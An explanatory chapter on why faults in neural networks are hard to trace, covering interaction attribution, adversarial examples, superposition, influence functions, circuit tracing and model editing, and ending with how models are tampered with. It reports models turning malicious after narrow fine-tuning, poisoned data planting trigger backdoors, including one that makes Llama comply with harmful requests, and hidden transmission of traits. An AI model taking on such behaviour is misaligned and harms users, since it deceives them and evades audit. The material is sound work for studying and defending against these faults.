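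SPEX can find causes that single-word scores miss. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true. The model wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", but *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing that word with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX identified a combination of four words, consisting of both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the error rate dropped to nearly zero.

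An explanation found for one model may not apply to another. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters failed the same question about as often, but SPEX traced its errors partly to the last sentence, a remark about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

Newer methods need fewer runs but make a further assumption. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that when a large group of inputs matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. In two tasks, removing one input from an important group left another important group more than 80% of the time. Their method fits a collection of small decision trees to the model's outputs and reads the interactions off the trees. On inputs with 60 to 512 parts, it matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. They also found that the trees do badly when important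 groups have no important subgroups, as in the fraud check, where the two flags matter together but neither matters alone.

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in 2026, also uses trees, but calculates the interactions from them exactly and can then correct for the difference between the trees and the real model. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, and can estimate interactions between pairs for more than 1,000 inputs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 inputs. On larger problems, the correction needs far more than nᵏ⁻¹ runs for interactions among up to k of n inputs, or far more than a million for groups of three among 1,000 inputs. Without the correction, any mistake in the trees carries over into the explanation. Such mistakes are also hard to measure with that many inputs, because exact answers are available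 only in special cases, such as models that are themselves made of trees.

The evidence for sparsity in ordinary language models is fairly good. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that the vast majority of interactions were close to zero. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers have so far tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

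Sparsity is a less safe assumption when somebody has tampered with the model, because an attacker can choose a rule that breaks it. Suppose a planted behaviour appears only when ten particular words are all visible. If a program hides each word with a probability of one half, all ten remain visible in an average of one version out of 1,024. An explanation that missed the rule could still predict the other 1,023 versions well and have a high R². All these methods also start from a text that the auditor supplies, and if that text lacks the trigger, hiding its words will not reveal what the trigger does.

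### Many small changes in the same direction

An attacker can also exploit the number of inputs to get a wrong answer from a model that nobody has tampered with. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. Suppose a model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score for "stop sign". Suppose also that about half the weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01.

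The attacker changes every value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than three of the 256 levels of brightness on an ordinary screen. Where the weight is negative, the attacker lowers the value, and elsewhere raises it. Each change then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and the changes add up:

coordinated changes: 150,528 × 0.0001 ≈ 15

If the attacker chose the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the effects would cancel. The typical total would grow only with the square root of the number of values:

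random changes: √150,528 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.04

Many classifiers treat a score as the logarithm of the odds, so a shift of 15 could move the model from 99.9% certainty that the image is not a stop sign to 99.9% certainty that it is. Random changes of the same size to each pixel would have practically no effect. A developer who tested the model by adding random noise would conclude that it was very stable.

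The attacker needs to know the sign of each weight. An attacker with white-box access can find all the signs in one pass of backpropagation, by calculating how the score changes with each input value instead of each parameter. An attacker who can only query the model and see the score could change one input value at a time, which would take about 150,000 queries for this simple model.

Real networks are not linear, but a network like the digit classifier behaves exactly like a linear model until a hidden unit switches on or off, so the same method often works for small changes to the inputs. For larger changes, the attacker can recalculate the slopes after each small step.

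The example also assumes that weights stay the same size as inputs are added. Developers usually give a unit with more inputs smaller starting weights, in proportion to 1/√n, to keep the unit's total in a manageable range. The effect of random changes would then stay constant as n grew, but the effect of coordinated changes would grow with √n, so an attacker would still gain from every extra input.

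Researchers have suspected a link between the number of inputs and vulnerability since they first identified adversarial examples, according to *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). In its experiments, the attacker can use only some of the directions within an image's 150,528 dimensions. The linear model suggests why this restriction should matter. If the attacker could change only 1,000 of the values, changing each by 0.01 would shift the score by just 0.1. A shift of 15 would require changing each value by 1.5, more than the whole range from black to white.

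### Detecting altered inputs

Researchers have proposed many detectors for altered images, so that a model that can't classify them correctly could at least refuse to answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of these detectors and found that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who did not know which one was in use.

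Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a good enough detector could use it to build a classifier that withstands changes half as large as those the detector can catch. This is a general reason to doubt claims about such detectors.

Suppose a system accepts every genuine image and labels it correctly. For any altered version within a distance ε, it either raises an alarm or still gives the right label. Now someone supplies an image that an attacker has altered by at most ε/2. The new classifier works in two steps:

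1. It searches all images within ε/2 of the one supplied until it finds one that raises no alarm. At least one exists, because the genuine original is within that distance.
2. It returns the system's label for the image it found. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the label must be right.

The search could not be completed in practice. If each of an image's 150,528 values can stay the same or move one level up or down, the number of images to search has more than 71,000 digits. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that a fast detector could catch changes that no fast classifier can withstand, which is why the title includes the word "nearly".

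Its practical use is to check claims about new detectors. If a detector works against changes of size ε, then a classifier trained on the same amount of data could withstand changes of ε/2. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. It is more likely that the inventors had tested their detectors against weak attacks than that they had unknowingly solved the harder problem of robust classification.

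### Which difficulties come from the inputs

A model with ten yes/no inputs has only 1,024 possible input combinations. An auditor can run all of them, record every output, and calculate every Shapley value and interaction exactly. With n such inputs, an exact Shapley value depends on 2ⁿ outputs whether the model has 100 parameters or a trillion, although a larger model takes more computation to run. Tramèr's proof doesn't involve the number of parameters either.

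Adversarial examples don't require many parameters. A model that adds up all 150,528 pixel values and multiplies the total by 0.01 has one parameter, and raising every value by 0.01 shifts its score by 15. More parameters may even help a model resist adversarial examples. Bubeck and Sellke's law implies that a smooth fit to 60,000 images takes about 47 million parameters if each image has 784 values, but about 9 billion if each has 150,528. The number of inputs is therefore one reason models need so many parameters, at least where the law's assumptions hold.

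The number of inputs determines how many interactions are possible, but the number of parameters limits how many a model can contain. A network with 101,770 parameters can't have 10³⁰¹ terms that all vary independently. Even a small model, though, can contain an interaction that is very hard to find from outside. For example, an alarm might go off when an odd number of 1,000 flags are set. If all combinations are equally common, an auditor who knows any 999 of the flags can predict whether the alarm will sound no better than chance. When it does sound, every flag gets the same Shapley value, 0.0005.

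A programmer could write that alarm in one line of code, without any learned parameters, and an auditor who read the line would understand it at once. If a neural network had learned the same rule, an auditor with white-box access could see all the parameters that compute it but would still have to work out what they do together.

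## Why a fault is hard to trace to particular parameters

Suppose the bank's loan program is ordinary software and wrongly rejects a customer. An engineer enters the same application again, gets the same rejection, and steps through the program to find the line responsible. The engineer then corrects it and tests that nothing else broke. Each of these steps is harder with a large neural network. The search often leads to a batch of training data or a direction in the activations, and rarely to a faulty parameter.

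### Reproducing the fault

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it normally draws one at random using those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If the wrong answer comes up 2% of the time, an engineer who asks 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it. Repairs are hard to confirm for the same reason, because an engineer needs about 150 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below 2%. An engineer with white-box access can read the probability of a short answer directly, but can't do this for a fault that takes many different wordings, because its probability is spread across all of them.

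Some faults are not visible in any single answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. One goblin in one answer is harmless, but the models mentioned them too often. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI understood the problem better with GPT-5.4, when it found that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

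### Five features in two dimensions

Once the engineer can reproduce the fault, they want to find which parameters cause it. If each hidden unit in the digit classifier detected one thing, they might be able to trace a wrong answer to one unit and its 785 parameters. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) points out that neurons in language models typically do several unrelated jobs. Researchers think this is partly due to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in its activations. A feature here is anything the network represents about its input, such as "this text is in French".

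*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the effect in very small networks and found that training arranges features in regular shapes, including pentagons. Suppose a layer has two activations and must store five features. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, 72° from its neighbours. The network stores a feature by adding its direction to the activations, and reads it by multiplying the activations by the same direction and adding up the products. The overlap is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 between neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 between features two places apart.

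| Feature | Direction | Reading when only "French" is present | Own reading after the engineer deletes the "French" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. French | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2. Poetry | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 3. Legal text | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.35 |
| 4. Recipe | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0.35 |
| 5. Computer code | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0.90 |

The network can clean up these readings by subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero. With only "French" present, "French" then reads 0.69 and the other four features read zero, which is good enough. The method also works when "French" and "poetry" are both present. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the same pentagon and reports that a feature reads 1.31 instead of 1 when its neighbour is also active, an error the network can tolerate.

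However, the network mistakes a French contract for a poem in some other language. "French" and "legal text" each have a value of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is below the threshold of 0.31, so both are removed. "Poetry" is a neighbour of both, so its value is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and it remains.

No parameter is responsible for this. All ten numbers in the direction column have the values training gave them, and they work for every feature on its own. The engineer can't move one direction out of the way, because the five gaps add up to 360° and widening one narrows another. Deleting the "French" direction from the activations does worse damage. The readings for legal texts and recipes, which should be 1, fall to 0.35 (last column).

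Models can tolerate superposition because few features are active at once, and because large models have far more dimensions than small ones. In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 1/√12,288, or 0.009. Changing one feature therefore disturbs each of the others very slightly, but it may disturb millions of them.

A neuron can respond to several features even when those features don't overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two features stored at right angles and then rotated by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both features, but their directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both features completely. An engineer who knew the rotation could therefore change one feature without affecting the other. The five features in the pentagon do overlap, so an engineer could not change each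 one separately even with full knowledge of their directions.

The 2022 paper was cautious about how far its results apply to real networks, and nobody can check by listing the true features of a large model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the hypothesis as treating the network as a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron would represent one concept. If that is right, a model with billions of parameters is hard to read partly because it has too few neurons to give each concept its own.

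### Searching the training data

The engineer could ask instead which training examples taught the model its mistake. The direct test is to remove one example, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can afford to retrain a large model once per example. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula:

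influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the answer being investigated. ∇L(z) is the list of slopes that backpropagation computes during training, one for each parameter, and ∇L(q) is the same list for q. H, called the Hessian, is a square grid that records how much each slope changes when each parameter changes. A large positive score means the model would have assigned q a lower probability if it had been trained without z.

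The estimate is good in a very simple case, such as a model with one parameter, w, that outputs w for every input. Nine of its ten training examples have the label 1, and the other is mislabeled 11. Training with squared error sets w to the average label, 2. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the slope for the bad example is 2 − 11 = −9. The formula predicts that removing this example will change w by −9/10 = −0.9. Retraining without it gives w = 1, a change of −1.

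The storage needed rises steeply with model size. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it would hold 10 billion numbers for the digit classifier and 3 × 10²² for GPT-3. Even the slopes for one training example take up as much space as the model. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) applied influence functions to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Storing every slope at 2 bytes would have taken over 500,000 terabytes.

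Practical methods therefore compress each list of slopes and keep only a rough version of H, calculated one layer at a time. Longer compressed lists improve accuracy but need more memory. For a single layer of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, H alone can exceed 80 gigabytes. Li and colleagues reduced storage by up to 20 times by keeping only the dominant patterns in the slopes. In one test, they scored 1,000 queries against 233,000 examples in 7 seconds. An earlier method took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading data. Speed is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for fine-tuning sets, which are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern training set.

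Accuracy is harder to fix, because the formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats the score as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, rather than as a prediction of how the model would change if it were retrained without that example.

Chance also makes faults hard to trace. Two training runs on identical data end with different parameters if they start from different random weights or take the examples in a different order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that when researchers removed single examples and retrained, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation close to zero. Averaging over hundreds of runs brought the correlation near 90%. A single example has a predictable effect on average, but chance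 has a larger effect in any particular run, and an engineer has only one run's model to debug.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether high-scoring training examples are relevant to the model's answer. In one case, they trained one model on data that included a set of sentences containing words like "himself", and another on the same data with those sentences removed. They then looked for cases where only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". The removed sentences must have made the difference in those cases, so a good method should rank them near the top. Across four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, the top-ranked examples were relevant on average. But they did not always contain the pattern or fact being tested, and the results varied with the method and the size of the model.

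In earlier work summarised by Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30–55% of cases, in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In another study they summarise, an ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact.

A fault may sometimes have no single source. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed every phrase of the type "a beautiful five days" from the training data. The model still learned to handle such phrases from related constructions. A fault learned in the same way would remain even if every example that looks like it were removed.

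Faults that appear late in training are easier to trace because there is less data to search. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines OLMo 2 7B, a model that began to comply with certain harmful requests after a late stage of training. The company trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, to find the training examples responsible. In Goodfire's own tests, retraining without those examples significantly reduced the behaviour.

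OpenAI found the origin of the goblins by comparing training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. It did not use influence functions or look inside the model in any other way. One of the reward scores used in training, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, favoured outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI believes this happened partly because it reused such outputs as training examples. This convincing diagnosis identifies a mistake in the training process but not which of the model's parameters hold the habit.

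### Searching inside the model

Activation patching tests which activations affect an answer. An engineer runs the model on "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and saves the activations. They then run it on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, but overwrite one activation with the saved value. If the answer changes from Sacramento to Austin, that activation carried the information about the state.

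A model the size of GPT-3 has 4.7 million hidden units in its feed-forward stages, so patching them one at a time would take that many runs for each token in the prompt. Engineers can patch whole layers instead, which is quicker but less informative. And if two units both carry the information, patching either one alone may change nothing.

Superposition suggests searching for features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network for this purpose. It takes the list of activations at one point in the model, converts it into a much longer list of features, and tries to rebuild the original activations from them:

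features = cut(E × activations)

rebuilt activations = D × features

E and D are grids of learned weights, and "cut" sets small or negative values to zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and keeps the number of active features small. Each column of D is then the direction of one feature. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly. Inspectors also use these features to look for planted backdoors.

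The autoencoder may not find the features the model uses. In the pentagon, French poetry produces the activations (1.31, 0.95), which the autoencoder can describe as "French" plus "poetry". If it has a spare feature, it can instead describe them as a single feature pointing halfway between those two. Training favours descriptions with fewer active features, so it favours the single feature when French poems are common enough.

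In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which connects features into a chain of steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the feed-forward stages of a model with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from one layer and help to reproduce the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the method proceeds as follows:

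1. It runs the model and records which features are active, typically around a hundred per token.
2. It adds a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's. These corrections have no interpretation.
3. It holds the attention patterns fixed and calculates how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer. The result is a graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt.
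4. It removes the parts that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and corrections and costs 20% of the behaviour explained.

Hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections can remain, and researchers group related features by hand to make sense of them.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with a transcoder of 30 million features. For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin". To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features found with the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is much better evidence than the graph alone, because the graph describes a replacement model that may work differently from the original.

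The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement is also imperfect. In tests on an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder without corrections predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts that the original got right, but not with high confidence.

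The original method held attention patterns fixed, so it could trace what information moved from one word to another but not why. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain these patterns. By then, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) had made the original method available for models whose parameters are public.

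A circuit found for one prompt may not apply to the next. Researchers have long studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each such prompt in three language models and concluded that no single circuit handles the task. The circuits varied systematically with the structure of the prompt and formed clusters, so an engineer might need to understand only a few variants. For an unfamiliar fault, though, nobody knows in advance how many variants there are.

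### A fault that led to ten features

The best example of successful debugging so far began in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes and it began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

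They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They then tested each feature by adding its direction to the original model's activations, a technique called steering. Ten features stood out because adding any one of them made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. They named the most effective one the "toxic persona". *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), a separate project, found features of this kind in Llama and Qwen models too.

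Narrowing 2.1 million candidates to ten is strong evidence that faults in large models are not always spread too thinly to find. But Wang and colleagues were helped by having the model from before the fault, knowing what the bad behaviour looked like, and having prompts that brought it out. They also located the fault in the activations, and the activity of a feature in the middle layer depends on the parameters of all the layers before it, which would number about 87 billion in a model shaped like GPT-3. The repair that worked best was fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, which completely suppressed the misbehaviour caused by the insecure code without using the fault's location.

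Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, later chose the features without a "before" model. They collected good and bad answers from one faulty model to the same prompts. They estimated how much each feature helped to produce each answer by multiplying the feature's activity above the average by the slope of the loss along its direction. One pass of backpropagation gives the estimate for all the features. The 100 features whose estimates differed most between bad and good answers included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 whose activity had changed most.

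Researchers used the method on two faults, general malice and a habit of agreeing with users' beliefs when the model shouldn't. The same feature ranked first for both. It was most active on heated political writing, and adding it made the model's answers aggressive and extreme. A shared cause is convenient for an engineer, but suppressing the feature to repair the faults might well change how the model writes about politics.

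### Changing the model

Model editing tries to correct one fact by a direct change to a few of the parameters. A feed-forward layer can work like a lookup table: a subject such as "Texas" produces a list of activations k, the key, and a grid of weights W turns it into Wk, which carries what the model knows about Texas. If the engineer wants the output to be v, the smallest change that achieves it is:

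new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

For any other key k′, the output then shifts by:

(v − Wk) × (k·k′) / (k·k)

The fraction at the end is the overlap between the two keys, if they have the same length. In the pentagon, a neighbour of the edited key receives 31% of the correction, and a key two places away receives 81% of it in reverse. The ROME method reduces such side effects by choosing a change that disturbs typical keys as little as possible. It can't remove them all, because a change that leaves some keys alone must be at right angles to every one of them, and no such change exists once those keys point in all available directions.

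An edit can also be too narrow. If the engineer changes the capital of Texas to Houston, the model should also answer "Houston" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It may not if that question uses different weights. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas, and the edit could leave that shortcut unchanged.

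*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layer where a model appears to store a fact is a poor guide to which layer to edit. The researchers located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that scrambles the subject of a sentence and then restores the activations at one layer to see whether the right answer comes back. They compared how strongly each layer restored a fact with how well editing that layer worked. After accounting for the choice of layer, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. The relationship was no stronger when they edited five layers at once instead of one.

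An engineer who has correctly located a fact in a model has learned almost nothing about where to change it, which is a serious problem for repair. This may be because information passes through many layers on its way to the answer, and an edit at any of those layers can overwrite it.

### Single parameters that matter enormously

Some parameters are important enough to find individually. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing just one of these parameters, which they called super weights, can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its test scores to the level of guessing.

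*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in five models. Setting the published super weights of OLMo-7B to zero raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Super weights are easy to locate because they cause extreme activations. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen only for their large size had no measurable effect, but those models may still have super weights that a search by size doesn't find.

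An engineer could therefore trace a fault that wrecks the whole model to one parameter. A model that answers well in general but is wrong about one customer or one city has a different kind of fault, because its super weights must be roughly correct for it to work at all.

Super weights are also a poor place to make repairs. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer instead raised it to 64%. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch to compensate. The patch recovered around 93% of the lost performance without restoring the original weight. This is only one person's experiment, but it fits the editing results in suggesting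 that a repair can work without reversing the original damage, even when the exact site is known.

### Checking that nothing else broke

Almost every parameter in an ordinary feed-forward layer enters the calculation for many unrelated inputs, so editing one might change any of the model's answers. In ordinary software, by contrast, a change to one function can't affect parts of the program that never use it, so the engineer knows roughly what to test again.

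Tests can put an upper limit on how often new faults occur. If an engineer tests 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds no new fault, they can be 95% confident that new faults affect fewer than about 3 prompts in 10,000. A service that answers a million prompts a day could still produce about 300 new wrong answers daily. To lower the limit to one prompt in a million, the engineer would have to check about 3 million answers. The limit applies only to the kinds of prompt that were sampled.

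Changing the training data instead also has side effects. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training examples containing creature words. It found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter for every creature would have removed good examples. The repair also came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. For that model, the company added an instruction to its coding product to reduce mentions of goblins, which left the habit in the parameters.

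### Models built to be read

The alternative is to train models whose parameters are easier to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For a simple task, such as correctly closing a quotation in computer code, the researchers then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuit was small enough to draw in full. According to a passage that VentureBeat quotes from the research, these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a comparable loss.

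The circuits also describe the model's general behaviour on a task, while Anthropic's graphs describe one prompt at a time. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a follow-up, examines whether individual weights have a meaning across all the training data, which is close to what a reviewer expects from a line of ordinary code.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that, at a given size, making a model's weights sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Sparse models are also extremely expensive to train and run, and a member of the team wrote in a forum post that OpenAI would probably never be able to train its leading models this way. The tasks with readable circuits are also much simpler than deciding on a loan.

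The researchers have begun to connect sparse models to ordinary ones, using trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. An engineer could then trace a fault in the sparse model, which is easier to read, and try the correction in the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, and the approach shares a weakness with circuit tracing, because an engineer can't trace a fault that the sparse model doesn't reproduce.

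## How models are tampered with and how little it changes

ChatGPT's goblins were an accident of training. Someone who wants a model to misbehave in a particular way can interfere at several points between the collection of the training data and the installation of the finished model:

| Point of entry | What the attacker needs | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to publish or alter text that the developer will collect | In the training data, if the developer keeps it |
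| Outsourced training | Control of the training process | In the contractor's own records |
| Fine-tuning | Control of some fine-tuning examples, or of a model that others build on | In the examples, and in small changes to many parameters |
| Stored parameters | The ability to overwrite the model's file | In large changes to a few parameters |
| Accompanying files and code | A way to get the victim to load a file or software package | In program instructions that a scanner can read |

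At the first four points the attacker changes the model itself, usually with little effect on its ordinary test results.

### Poisoned training data

Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Large models would then be hard to poison, because they train on so much text that controlling 0.1% of it would be impractical.

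Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

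The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than normal text, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

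With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poison. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

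Poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a developer searching the largest training set would be looking for 250 poisoned documents among 155 million.

Clean documents practically never contain the trigger, so the corrections they cause probably do little to undo what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of rounds of correction that include poisoned examples before it learns the attack. They saw signs of this when they taught a partly trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them, presumably because the same number of examples was then spread over fewer rounds. Otherwise, success depended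 on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data.

Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much text, or for a model with a trillion parameters. A backdoor that approves particular loans might also take more examples to learn than one that simply produces gibberish. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

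They also did not try to slip documents into a real developer's data. Putting text on the web is probably not the main obstacle. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training set. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model. The attacker would still have to get the documents past whatever filters the developer uses.

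### Outsourced training

A contractor like Snoogle can write the training examples itself rather than hope that someone collects its documents. It can also choose the training procedure, and keep adjusting both until the backdoor works and the accuracy looks normal.

*BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, made this danger widely known. Its best-known example, reproduced in Smith and Ingram's *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), is a road-sign classifier that recognises stop signs correctly unless there is a yellow square on them, in which case it reports a speed limit sign. In the paper's experiments, the trigger still lowered a backdoored network's accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points after the network was retrained on a different recognition task. A customer who adapts a contractor's model can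 therefore inherit a weakened form of the backdoor without seeing the original training data.

The customer receives a file of new parameters and has no untampered version to compare it with. Any false training examples stay on the contractor's computers. A contractor can even tamper with a model by changing only the random numbers used in training, in which case there are no false examples to find.

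### Fine-tuning

Most companies that adapt a language model start from one that someone else trained. An attacker can supply some of those companies' fine-tuning examples, perhaps by working for a firm that writes them, or can publish a fine-tuned model and wait for others to use it.

Souly and colleagues tested the first route on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The poisoned examples taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without poison. The researchers got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service,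 so this kind of tampering doesn't require access to the parameters.

Someone who read those fine-tuning examples could notice harmful requests with compliant answers, but reading the data may not always help. *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, describes a "teacher" model that the researchers had instructed to love owls. They had it write sequences of numbers, filtered out anything that was not a plain number sequence, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although owls appeared nowhere in the data.

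The researchers also passed on malicious tendencies this way, even after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that it depends on shared starting parameters rather than on a message about owls that a reader could decode from the numbers. If both models start with the same parameters and training moves the teacher's slightly, training the student to copy any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its parameters in a similar direction. The paper proves this for a single small step of training.

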